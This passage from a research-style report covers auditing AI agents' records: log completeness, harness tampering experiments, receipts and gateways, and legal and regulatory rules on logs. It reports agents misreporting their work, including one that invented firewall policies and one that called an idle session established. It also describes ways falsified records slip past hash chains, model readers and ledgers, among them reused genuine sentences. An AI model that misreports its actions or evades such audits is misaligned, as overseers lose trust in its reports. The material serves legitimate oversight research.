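A claim that nothing was wrong is harder to support than a claim that something was. One Idle neighbour proves that a session is down, but the agent can support "no other neighbours were affected" only if it checked all of them. R1's summary covers only the kind of routes the agent asked about, so if R1 also has IPv6 neighbours, an IPv4 summary omits them. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests language models on a strict version of this rule, under which a negative answer is justified only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

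The checker also has to know why a result is empty. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives each required piece of evidence one of four labels: it has a value, the search succeeded and found nothing, the search failed, or the data are out of date. An agent that can't reach the monitoring system must not report "no outage" and has to say what is missing or refer the decision to a person. VIRP's authenticated error records would let a checker tell a failed query from an empty reply.

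Even a successful search may miss something. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) distinguishes finding no record in one search from establishing that there is none among the relevant records. NabaOS checks only that the tool returned nothing, so it could approve the claim "no errors on the link" even if the tool searched the wrong interface.

*VIGIL* (2026), which describes an IT support agent, gives an example of such a broad conclusion. A user asked how to make a computer faster. The agent found the processor at 9% use, the disk at 0.6% and no abnormal processes, and concluded that the computer was performing normally. The paper counts this as a success, but the summary lists no readings for memory or the network connection, so "no problem with the processor, disk or processes" would have been a safer report.

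### Proofs that the model ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, without revealing private data such as the model's weights. The verifier doesn't need to rerun the model and, unlike with a MAC, typically doesn't need a secret key that could also be used to forge a proof.

Basu argues that receipts are more useful for catching false reports, and the main reason is convincing. A model can run exactly as designed and still write "Established" after reading "Idle", and the proof would be valid because the computation was correct. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) warns of a similar problem with medical data. If an agent chooses the wrong statistical test, the system can still produce a valid proof for that test.

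Basu's other reason is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites another system that needs 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a ten-token report would take 25 minutes to prove. This argument may not last, because the methods are improving. *Towards Verifiable AI* presents a method that takes milliseconds, although it relies on an assumption about the model's internal values instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

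Unlike receipts, proofs would protect against the problem *NanoZK* (2026) addresses, in which a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model or returns an answer the advertised model didn't produce. A company that paid for a carefully tested network agent might want evidence, which VIRP's log can't provide, that this agent and not a cheaper one proposed resetting R1.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a single proof for a whole run that would show where each outside response came from and whether the agent's code handled it correctly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts the time for this kind of proof at about 120 seconds. The method authenticates responses sent over TLS, the encryption that websites use, so it wouldn't directly cover a collector that logs in to routers over SSH.

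*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes such proofs as currently practical for an agent's local tools and smaller models, but too computationally demanding for large language models. The proofs could suit the program that compares a report with the log. R1's owner might prove to R2's owner, without showing the log, that an agreed program had found no contradiction between the report and the anchored log. R2's owner would still have to decide whether the program's rules were strict enough.

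## What the record leaves out

Suppose that at 14:03, just after the approved reset, somebody used the collector's account to reset every BGP session on R1 with `clear ip bgp *`, and the log has no entry for it. All five entries are still genuine and in the right order, and the newest still matches the chain head that an outsider stored.

The log has integrity because nobody has changed its entries, but it is incomplete because one command was never recorded. Hash chains, MACs and signatures protect only entries that exist. An anchored chain head can expose truncation, but it can't reveal the missing command because no chain head ever covered it.

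A log can also record an event but omit the details that matter. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the data returned. Such an action is "covered" but not "recoverable". VIRP's v1 observations can have this problem, since they don't identify the command or the device.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a party's own log can't confirm that the party followed the rules, however well cryptography protects it. The proof starts from a specific claim, with its policy, period, records and decision rule fixed before anyone looks at the evidence. For R1, the claim might be: "Every change the agent made to R1 on 1 September had a signed approval for that command and device." An auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

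- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one change broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every change, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The proof takes five steps:

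1. Imagine a history in which the agent made one change to R1, the approved reset. The claim is true.
2. Imagine a second history that is the same except that the agent also made an unapproved change, and its side left that change out of the log. The claim is false.
3. Both histories leave the same log, with the same digests, signatures and chain heads.
4. A rule that reads only this log has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict.
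5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log in which every recorded change complies, because another change could always have gone unrecorded. Anchoring the log doesn't help, because an unrecorded change doesn't affect the anchored entries.

A claim is easier to contradict than to support. If an independent record shows that the agent made a change, and a complete list of approvals doesn't include that change, then the claim that it was approved is false whatever else happened. But in one of Zhao's invented cases, a server lost an hour of its log during a storage migration. The approval might have been in the lost part, so the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "contradicted".

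Zhao assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never adds ones it didn't take. This assumption is generous, given that Howard's AI invented firewall policies. But the impossibility result doesn't need it, because if the party could also invent entries, more histories would fit the same log and "supported" would be no easier to reach.

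Zhao also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. VIRP's collector counts as an independent writer if R2's owner distrusts only the agent. But if the owner distrusts the company that runs both the agent and the collector, the collector's log is that company's own account, and the proof applies to it.

Support therefore requires an independent record, but independence alone may not be enough. The record must also be one that would have shown any violation, such as the log of a gateway that every change must pass through.

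### The Hearsay experiments

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what an outsider can learn from the record written by an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it.

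Language models made these judgements and had to quote the relevant file and line. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. People re-judged a sample of the wider audit, but that sample didn't include this property.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the record of aider, an open-source coding agent, and making aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, because aider had computed it over the false text.

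Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its records were missing some tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

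Dai and colleagues then asked readers to spot false records. They removed, changed or added one piece of text in each of 115 records, and mixed the altered records with the originals.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

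Most readers missed at least half of the alterations. Gemini caught far more, but only by also flagging many genuine records as false. If one record in ten were false, more than four in five of the records it flagged would be genuine.

The models were much better at understanding the records than at checking them. In 74% to 91% of runs, they correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on. But they overestimated the share of their citations that was independent of the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A stronger model might notice more inconsistencies, but a cleanly omitted reply may not create any.

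Dai and colleagues checked the harness's record against a separate ledger. A harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so one program logged the traffic between the harness and the model, and another logged processes and file changes. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the record as additions or changes.

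In the strictest test, the comparison rules were fixed before any records were collected, and the harnesses had no network route around the logging program. The software caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records for added or changed text. It reported omissions in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, where the harness had dropped real tool calls.

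This result depended on a careful list of exemptions, because harnesses legitimately write some text that never reaches the model. In an earlier test with only the exemptions chosen in advance, the software flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Dai and colleagues then read the records and added more exemptions, which cut the number flagged to one.

In the strict test, the ledger missed one change, which turned "FAILED" into "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. That output never went back to the model, so it never passed the point where the ledger recorded text. Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false text that would pass. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A one-line fix stopped the reuse of genuine sentences in a later round, but the fixed rule also flagged two genuine records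 out of 21 from one harness.

In the hardest case, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The half of the ledger that logged model traffic then contained the same false result as the record. The other half had logged the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. A compromised VIRP collector could similarly give the agent a false "Established" and write the same reply in its log. Comparing the agent's transcript with that log would not expose the false reply, so the evidence would have to come from R1 or the network around it.

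The ledger's operator could rewrite it too. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the strict test, and the copies matched the ledger exactly. In later tests of two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. All the experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for long sessions on a network.

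### Sequence numbers, receipts and gateways

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing recorders, called witnesses, at five points that an agent can't easily avoid: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation of work. Each witness numbers the events on its channel. If event 9 arrives without event 8, the gap raises an alarm at once.

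The numbers show gaps only on channels that have a witness, so Sardianos and colleagues want the operator to publish a signed list of the watched channels and the known unwatched ones before the system starts. An investigator could then tell lost evidence from evidence that was never collected. HANSARD is a design that nobody has yet built or tested.

VIRP numbers its observations too, and Howard says that gaps in the numbering indicate missing observations. But the collector assigns the numbers, so an intruder who used the collector's password to log in directly could run `clear ip bgp *` without using a number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured a similar weakness in simulations. When individual records went missing at random, the 95% range estimated from the gaps contained the true number of actions in 94.4% of trials. When 5% of actions bypassed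 the gateway that assigned the numbers, the range contained it in only 0.2% of trials.

The service that an agent calls can record the exchange even if the agent's side records nothing. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt containing the result, the time and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. The owner's encryption key is inside the signed token that authorises the agent, so the agent can't substitute another key. The owner finds the receipts by searching the log for the token's hash.

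If R1 worked this way, it would sign a receipt for each of the agent's commands, and the collector couldn't forge or withhold the receipts. But Sello would need a change to catch the unlogged `clear ip bgp *`. Someone who logged in with the collector's password wouldn't present a Sello token, so R1 would have to issue receipts for every login.

The main obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 because services have little reason to take part. Overhead is a smaller problem, since each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond to process. A search that finds no receipts doesn't prove that the agent did nothing, because it may have used services that don't issue them. Even with full adoption, a log could hold twenty receipts and return only ten, and all ten would verify. An owner who suspects this can download the whole log, or have services publish to several logs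 and search them all.

A gateway can prevent some omissions by refusing to act until it has stored a record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. The program writes each decision to a hash chain before returning it, and returns an error if the write fails. Shaw subjected it to crashes, network failures, full disks and other faults in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's software had a record.

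For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each write before it was safely on disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that the agent's software had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because the lost entries were the newest ones.

The faults also caused some recorded decisions to arrive too late or not at all, so a recorded "allow" doesn't prove that the call ran. By default, the agent's software lets a call go ahead when the gateway doesn't answer, and leaves only a marker that this happened. Operators who want a recorded decision for every action have to change this setting.

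A gateway's log is complete only if nothing can bypass the gateway. The agent's host can reach R1 only through VIRP's collector, but an engineer at the router's console or an intruder with the device passwords can bypass the collector, so its log can miss what they do.

### Second writers on a network

Many networks already keep records that could reveal a command missing from the collector's log.

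| Record | What it could show about R1 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TACACS+ command accounting | Each command, with the account, source address and time | The router's replies, and changes made through interfaces that the accounting doesn't cover |
| Syslog | Events that R1 reports, such as a session going up or down | Most queries, often the exact command, and messages lost on the way |
| Configuration archive | Lasting changes to R1's settings, however someone made them | Queries, resets, and changes that someone undid before the next copy |
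| Traffic records | Who connected to R1, when, and how much data they exchanged | Commands inside encrypted sessions, and anything typed at the router's console |

The TACACS+ protocol lets routers check logins and permissions with a central server. With command accounting turned on, R1 also sends that server the commands that people and programs run. This is the closest match to VIRP's log, but on Cisco routers administrators turn on accounting separately for each privilege level, and some record only the commands that need high privileges. With that setting, R1 would report the reset but not the three queries. The server can also approve or refuse each command before R1 runs it, which would limit what an intruder could do with the collector's password.

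Syslog is the standard way for devices to send event messages to a server. If `clear ip bgp *` brought down several working sessions at 14:03, R1 would normally send a message about each one. It might send none about the approved reset, because that session was already down. Many devices send syslog messages without waiting for confirmation, so messages can be lost unnoticed. Some routers can number their messages, which exposes gaps as HANSARD's counters do.

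A configuration archive stores regular copies of R1's settings. The copies would not show either reset, since neither changes a setting. They would show a new BGP neighbour that someone added and left in place, even if they did so through an interface that command accounting doesn't cover.

Traffic records usually summarise connections without their contents. In the terms of *Auditable Agents*, they cover an action but don't make it recoverable. A switch between the collector and R1 can produce these records, so they needn't depend on either machine. A full packet capture on the link between R1 and R2 would reveal more, because BGP messages usually travel unencrypted. It could show whether the session came back after the reset, which would directly test the agent's claim that it was "now Established".

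The first three records all rely on information from R1, so an intruder who controls the router could falsify them. If the collector's administrators also run the TACACS+ server, its records add little for someone who distrusts those administrators. If the collector's account has enough privileges, an intruder could also use it to turn accounting off. The configuration archive might reveal this, unless the intruder restored the setting before the next copy.

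### Four commands and five records

In the BGP case, the collector's log lists four commands on R1: three queries and one reset. Suppose the TACACS+ server has five records under the collector's account.

| Time | Command in the accounting record | Matching entry in VIRP's log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | `show ip bgp summary` | 1 |
| 14:01 | `show interfaces` | 2 |
| 14:02 | `clear ip bgp 10.0.12.2` | 3 and 4 |
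| 14:03 | `clear ip bgp *` | None |
| 14:04 | `show ip bgp summary` | 5 |

The count alone would prove little, because an extra record can be harmless. Software that logs in to a Cisco router often sends `terminal length 0` first, so that the router doesn't pause after each screen of text. VIRP logs in again for every command, so sending this each time would have produced eight records. A single extra record could be a request for the full configuration, if the reply was too long for VIRP's hash chain, but neither explanation fits `clear ip bgp *`.

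If the accounting is accurate, somebody used the collector's account to reset every session. One unmatched record is enough to contradict the claim that VIRP's log lists every command from that account. It isn't enough to show that the agent was responsible, because there are at least three explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Someone used the account from another machine | The source address in the accounting record |
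| The agent requested the command, and the collector ran it without logging it | The agent's transcript, or records of traffic between the agent's host and the collector |
| An intruder on the collector's host ran it | Records of logins and programs on that host |

Zhao describes a similar case in which an agent's log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. People shared the agent's account, so the auditor couldn't tell who had sent the fourth, and the verdict on it was "undecidable". The claim that the agent made no unapproved change to R1 is also undecidable, unless further evidence links the command to the agent and a complete list of approvals shows that nobody approved the command.

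The fifth record also doesn't show what the command did. The auditor would need syslog messages from R1 or records from its neighbours to find out. If several working sessions dropped at 14:03, the agent's statement that no other neighbours were affected would be false, even if the agent knew nothing about the extra command.

The collector's entries should also be checked against the server's records. If the server had no record of a query at 14:04, the collector might have invented entry 5, or the accounting record might have been lost. A traffic record of a connection at that time would make the second explanation more likely, though it couldn't show which command the connection carried.

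Matching the two logs can be difficult because they share no identifier, so the auditor has to match entries by command, account and time. Entries 1 and 5 came from identical commands, and only the time distinguishes them. If the extra command had been a third `show ip bgp summary` run a second after the last one, and the clocks differed slightly, the auditor might not be able to tell which query was missing from VIRP's log.

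If both logs had listed the same four commands, each would have made the other more credible. They still wouldn't have proved that nothing else happened, because both could have missed a change made through an interface that neither log covers.

### Estimating what both logs missed

Over a longer period, the overlap between two logs can give a rough estimate of how many commands are missing from both. Suppose the collector logged 90 commands, the router logged 80, and 72 appear in both. The collector logged 72 of the router's 80, or 90%. If it also logged 90% of all commands, there were 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 in total. The two logs together contain 98 different commands, so about two are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

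Theodoro tested this on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that carried the logs. The estimate combined two activity logs with a record of the system's final state, and its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs did not meet the test's rules, mostly because the laptop running them slept or slowed down. Counting them as failures gives 269 of 300, too low to establish the 90% success rate Theodoro had set as the target.

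Without the record of the final state, with just the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both logs. R1's accounting and syslog records could fail together in the same way if they travel over one link. A configuration archive would fail differently, but it can't help estimate the number of missed resets because it doesn't record resets.

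The estimate also depends on matching records accurately. In simulations of infrastructure work, the estimated range contained the true number in 94.6% of trials when each action had an exact identifier, but in only 40.1% when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. VIRP and TACACS+ records would need a shared identifier to avoid this problem.

The method fails more dangerously when the logs tend to miss the same actions. Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state, and the success rate fell to 18.7%. The range barely widened, so the error didn't show in the result. An intruder who wanted to hide changes would try to keep them out of every log, so the method is better suited to accidental losses than to deliberate ones.

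## What courts, regulators and standards ask of such records

Suppose R2's owner sues R1's owner in a US federal court over the unlogged `clear ip bgp *` and offers the collector's log and the TACACS+ records as evidence. The judge has to decide whether the records are admissible before a jury can see them.

### Getting a log into evidence

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For a machine's output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party describe the process that produced it and show that the process gives accurate results. This used to require a witness in court, but since December 2017 two further rules have let a qualified person certify the record in writing instead.

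| Rule | What it covers | Certificate in the BGP case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | A record generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result | An engineer explains how the collector queries a router and stores the reply | Whether R1's reply was true, and whether the log is complete |
| 902(14) | Data copied from a device, storage medium or file | A technician hashes the log on the collector's disk and the copy for the court, and certifies that the hashes match | Whether someone changed the log before the technician hashed it |

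According to Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, the certificate must give the certifier's qualifications, the substance of the testimony they would give at trial, and the process they followed, rather than simply assert that the record is authentic. The other side must receive the evidence and the certificate in advance. A documented chain of custody makes the certificate easier to write, but the documentation must be accurate. For example, an engineer who relied on the May revision of VIRP would have certified that the collector signed every observation, although it signed none.

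A matching hash shows that the court's copy is identical to the original data, as *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* explains, but it doesn't reveal changes made before the copying. If R1's owner had deleted entry 5 before the technician arrived, the shortened log and its copy would still match. An anchored chain head could expose the deletion, but Rule 902(14) doesn't require one, and an ordinary text file can qualify as easily as a hash chain.

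*Cryptographic Chain of Custody*, from the forensic software project VERDICT, describes an AI agent that examines digital evidence and records its work in a signed hash chain. Earlier versions wrongly stated that Rule 902(14) required a timestamp from an independent third party. A correction in June 2026 withdrew this claim, and the project had already removed its Bitcoin anchoring by then.

The correction is legally sound, but an outside timestamp would still make the evidence stronger. By default, VERDICT signs with a key on the analyst's own computer, so anyone with that key could rewrite the log and sign it again. The document's claim that a court could establish the record's integrity without trusting the analyst is therefore too strong. The verification program can also return an overall pass for a placeholder signature, although its output separately marks the signature as unverified.

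### Why admission doesn't settle the truth

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, points out that a Rule 902(13) certificate covers authenticity but not reliability, so the other side can still object that the information is wrong. If the judge admits VIRP's log, R1's owner could argue that an intruder controlled the router or that too many people held the MAC keys, and the jury would decide how much weight to give the log.

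Hearsay rules may not stop R1's engineer from testifying that the agent said the session was Established. These rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court, and an AI system isn't a person. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements, then use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

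The committee doubts that the hearsay rule is appropriate here, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine software. Under either approach, the engineer's opponent could test the agent's statement against VIRP's log. But the log can also contain the agent's opinions, because each request for a change includes the agent's justification. A MAC can help detect changes to the wording of that justification, but it can't establish that the reasoning is sound.

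The committee's own proposal is Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that amounted to an expert opinion but was offered without an expert. Most people who commented on the term "machine-generated" found it too broad. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence, added a duty to notify the other side, and required an expert to explain the system in all but exceptional circumstances. It then held the draft back for further study.

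The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee also declined to advance it in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

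If the revised draft became law, it would probably cover the agent's diagnosis of a password mismatch but not the router's "Idle" status, because reading out a status isn't expert opinion. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A chain of custody would help with all of these, but it wouldn't show that the agent's diagnoses are usually right. The opposing party could cite the false diagnoses that Tseng and colleagues found on healthy networks.

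A separate draft, Rule 901(c), concerns evidence that generative AI may have fabricated, including text. A party who called the log a fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The party offering the log would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than Rule 901(a) sets. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps and gaps in custody that gave someone an opportunity to tamper. Under that proposal, an unexplained gap in a collector's anchors might help a challenger. The committee discussed deepfakes again on 15 October 2026 but has not approved the draft. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

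### Logging under the EU AI Act

US evidence rules apply to records that somebody already has. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires certain records to exist, but only for high-risk AI systems. Three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
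- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under the control of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines this infrastructure by reference to another EU law, whose list includes internet exchange points, data centres and public telecoms networks. An agent that runs an ordinary company's office network is therefore outside this category.

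Even an agent on a public telecoms network may not count as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance don't qualify. An agent sold to reset BGP sessions faster would probably fall outside the logging duties, while one designed to keep emergency calls working during a fault could be high-risk. The original Act's recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, an exclusion that may cover some agents that manage firewalls.

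This gives providers considerable influence over the classification, since they define the intended purpose. An agent sold for convenience is harder to classify if its mistakes could cut off emergency calls. If it counted as high-risk, national authorities would have a role in supervising it, even if one company had built both the agent and its underlying model. The amended Article 75, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes critical infrastructure systems from the EU AI Office's exclusive powers over such products.

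The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include critical digital infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

None of the EU AI Act's three logging articles requires tamper evidence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't prescribe hash chains, signatures or anchors for logs. A log that its administrator can edit could therefore meet the wording of Article 12. VIRP would do more to make tampering evident than the Act requires. Its records of refused commands would also help a deployer identify risks.

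VIRP's log omits the tickets the agent read and what it told the engineer, which can matter as much for monitoring an AI system as the replies from R1. The operator would have to record these separately and decide which events are relevant under Article 12.

### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. The international draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still in preparation in 2025. The 2026 amendment cites late standards as one reason complying with the Act had become harder than expected. Zhao, writing after the amendment, still describes standards bodies as drafting guidance on logging.

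Companies that follow a finished European standard are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act only after the European Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An operator who designs a log around a draft standard may still have to change the log.

The IETF draft known as AIMS, which describes how AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act, has a stricter rule on tampering. Zhao quotes it as "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". An IETF working group has adopted the draft, but the rule binds only those who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty.

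VIRP's hash chain and MACs would help an operator meet this rule, though an outsider who distrusts the operator would also need an anchored chain head.

AIMS sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao points out that these include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record for R1 could therefore show that the agent asked to reset BGP, but not whether it meant one neighbour or all of them. VIRP's v2 format avoids this problem if somebody keeps the command text, because its command digest covers the whole command.

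The AIMS draft also doesn't count a click in the agent's own interface as authorisation. Permission has to come from an authorisation server, a separate program that issues it in a form others can check. VIRP's signed approvals offer similar protection for high-risk changes, but an operator would have to connect them to such a server to follow AIMS. VIRP's acknowledgements for lower-risk changes may be no more than a click. AIMS leaves each operator to write the policy on which changes need permission and to decide what counts as compliance.

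### Logs on the electricity grid

If R1 belonged to a North American power company, it might also fall under the mandatory security standards of NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. Under Requirement R4 of CIP-007-6, which took effect in 2016, companies must log successful logins, failed logins and malicious code that their systems detect, as far as the equipment allows. For the most critical systems, they must keep these logs for 90 days where technically feasible and review a summary or sample at least every 15 days.

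R4 doesn't require companies to log each command or to make the logs tamper-evident, but the login records could serve as a second record of the collector's activity. VIRP's collector logs in separately for each command, so each observation should match a login on the router. In the BGP case, R1 might list five logins while VIRP's log lists only four commands. The mismatch would reveal an unexplained login, but not that someone had used it to run `clear ip bgp *`.

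A newer NERC standard, CIP-015-1, comes closer to a chain of custody. It covers the monitoring of traffic inside protected networks and requires companies to protect the data they collect against unauthorised deletion and modification. An anchored hash chain could reveal such changes, but the company would still need access controls and backups to prevent them.

### How long to keep the records

If the AI Act's six-month retention minimum already applied, a deployer could delete an observation from 1 September 2026 in March 2027. A dispute can easily start later. US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit, so an operator who expects a lawsuit has to suspend routine deletion. The operator also has to keep whatever an auditor needs to check the records, which for VIRP includes the old MAC keys, the session handshakes and the text of the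 commands.

Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long organisations can keep these records, because a network log can identify the person who approved a change, the engineer who logged in and the customers whose addresses appear in a router's reply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act make their six-month minimum retention period subject to data protection law. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, although it can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim.

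A VIRP operator could erase an old reply without breaking the hash chain, but the digest left behind may still count as personal data if someone could use it to confirm a guessed username. Approval entries that identify the approver raise a similar problem, because removing the name would break the next link in the chain. An operator can reduce this risk by giving each approver a random identifier and keeping the list of names elsewhere. The operator could then erase a name from the list without breaking the chain, but an auditor could no longer tell from the operator's records who had approved the reset.
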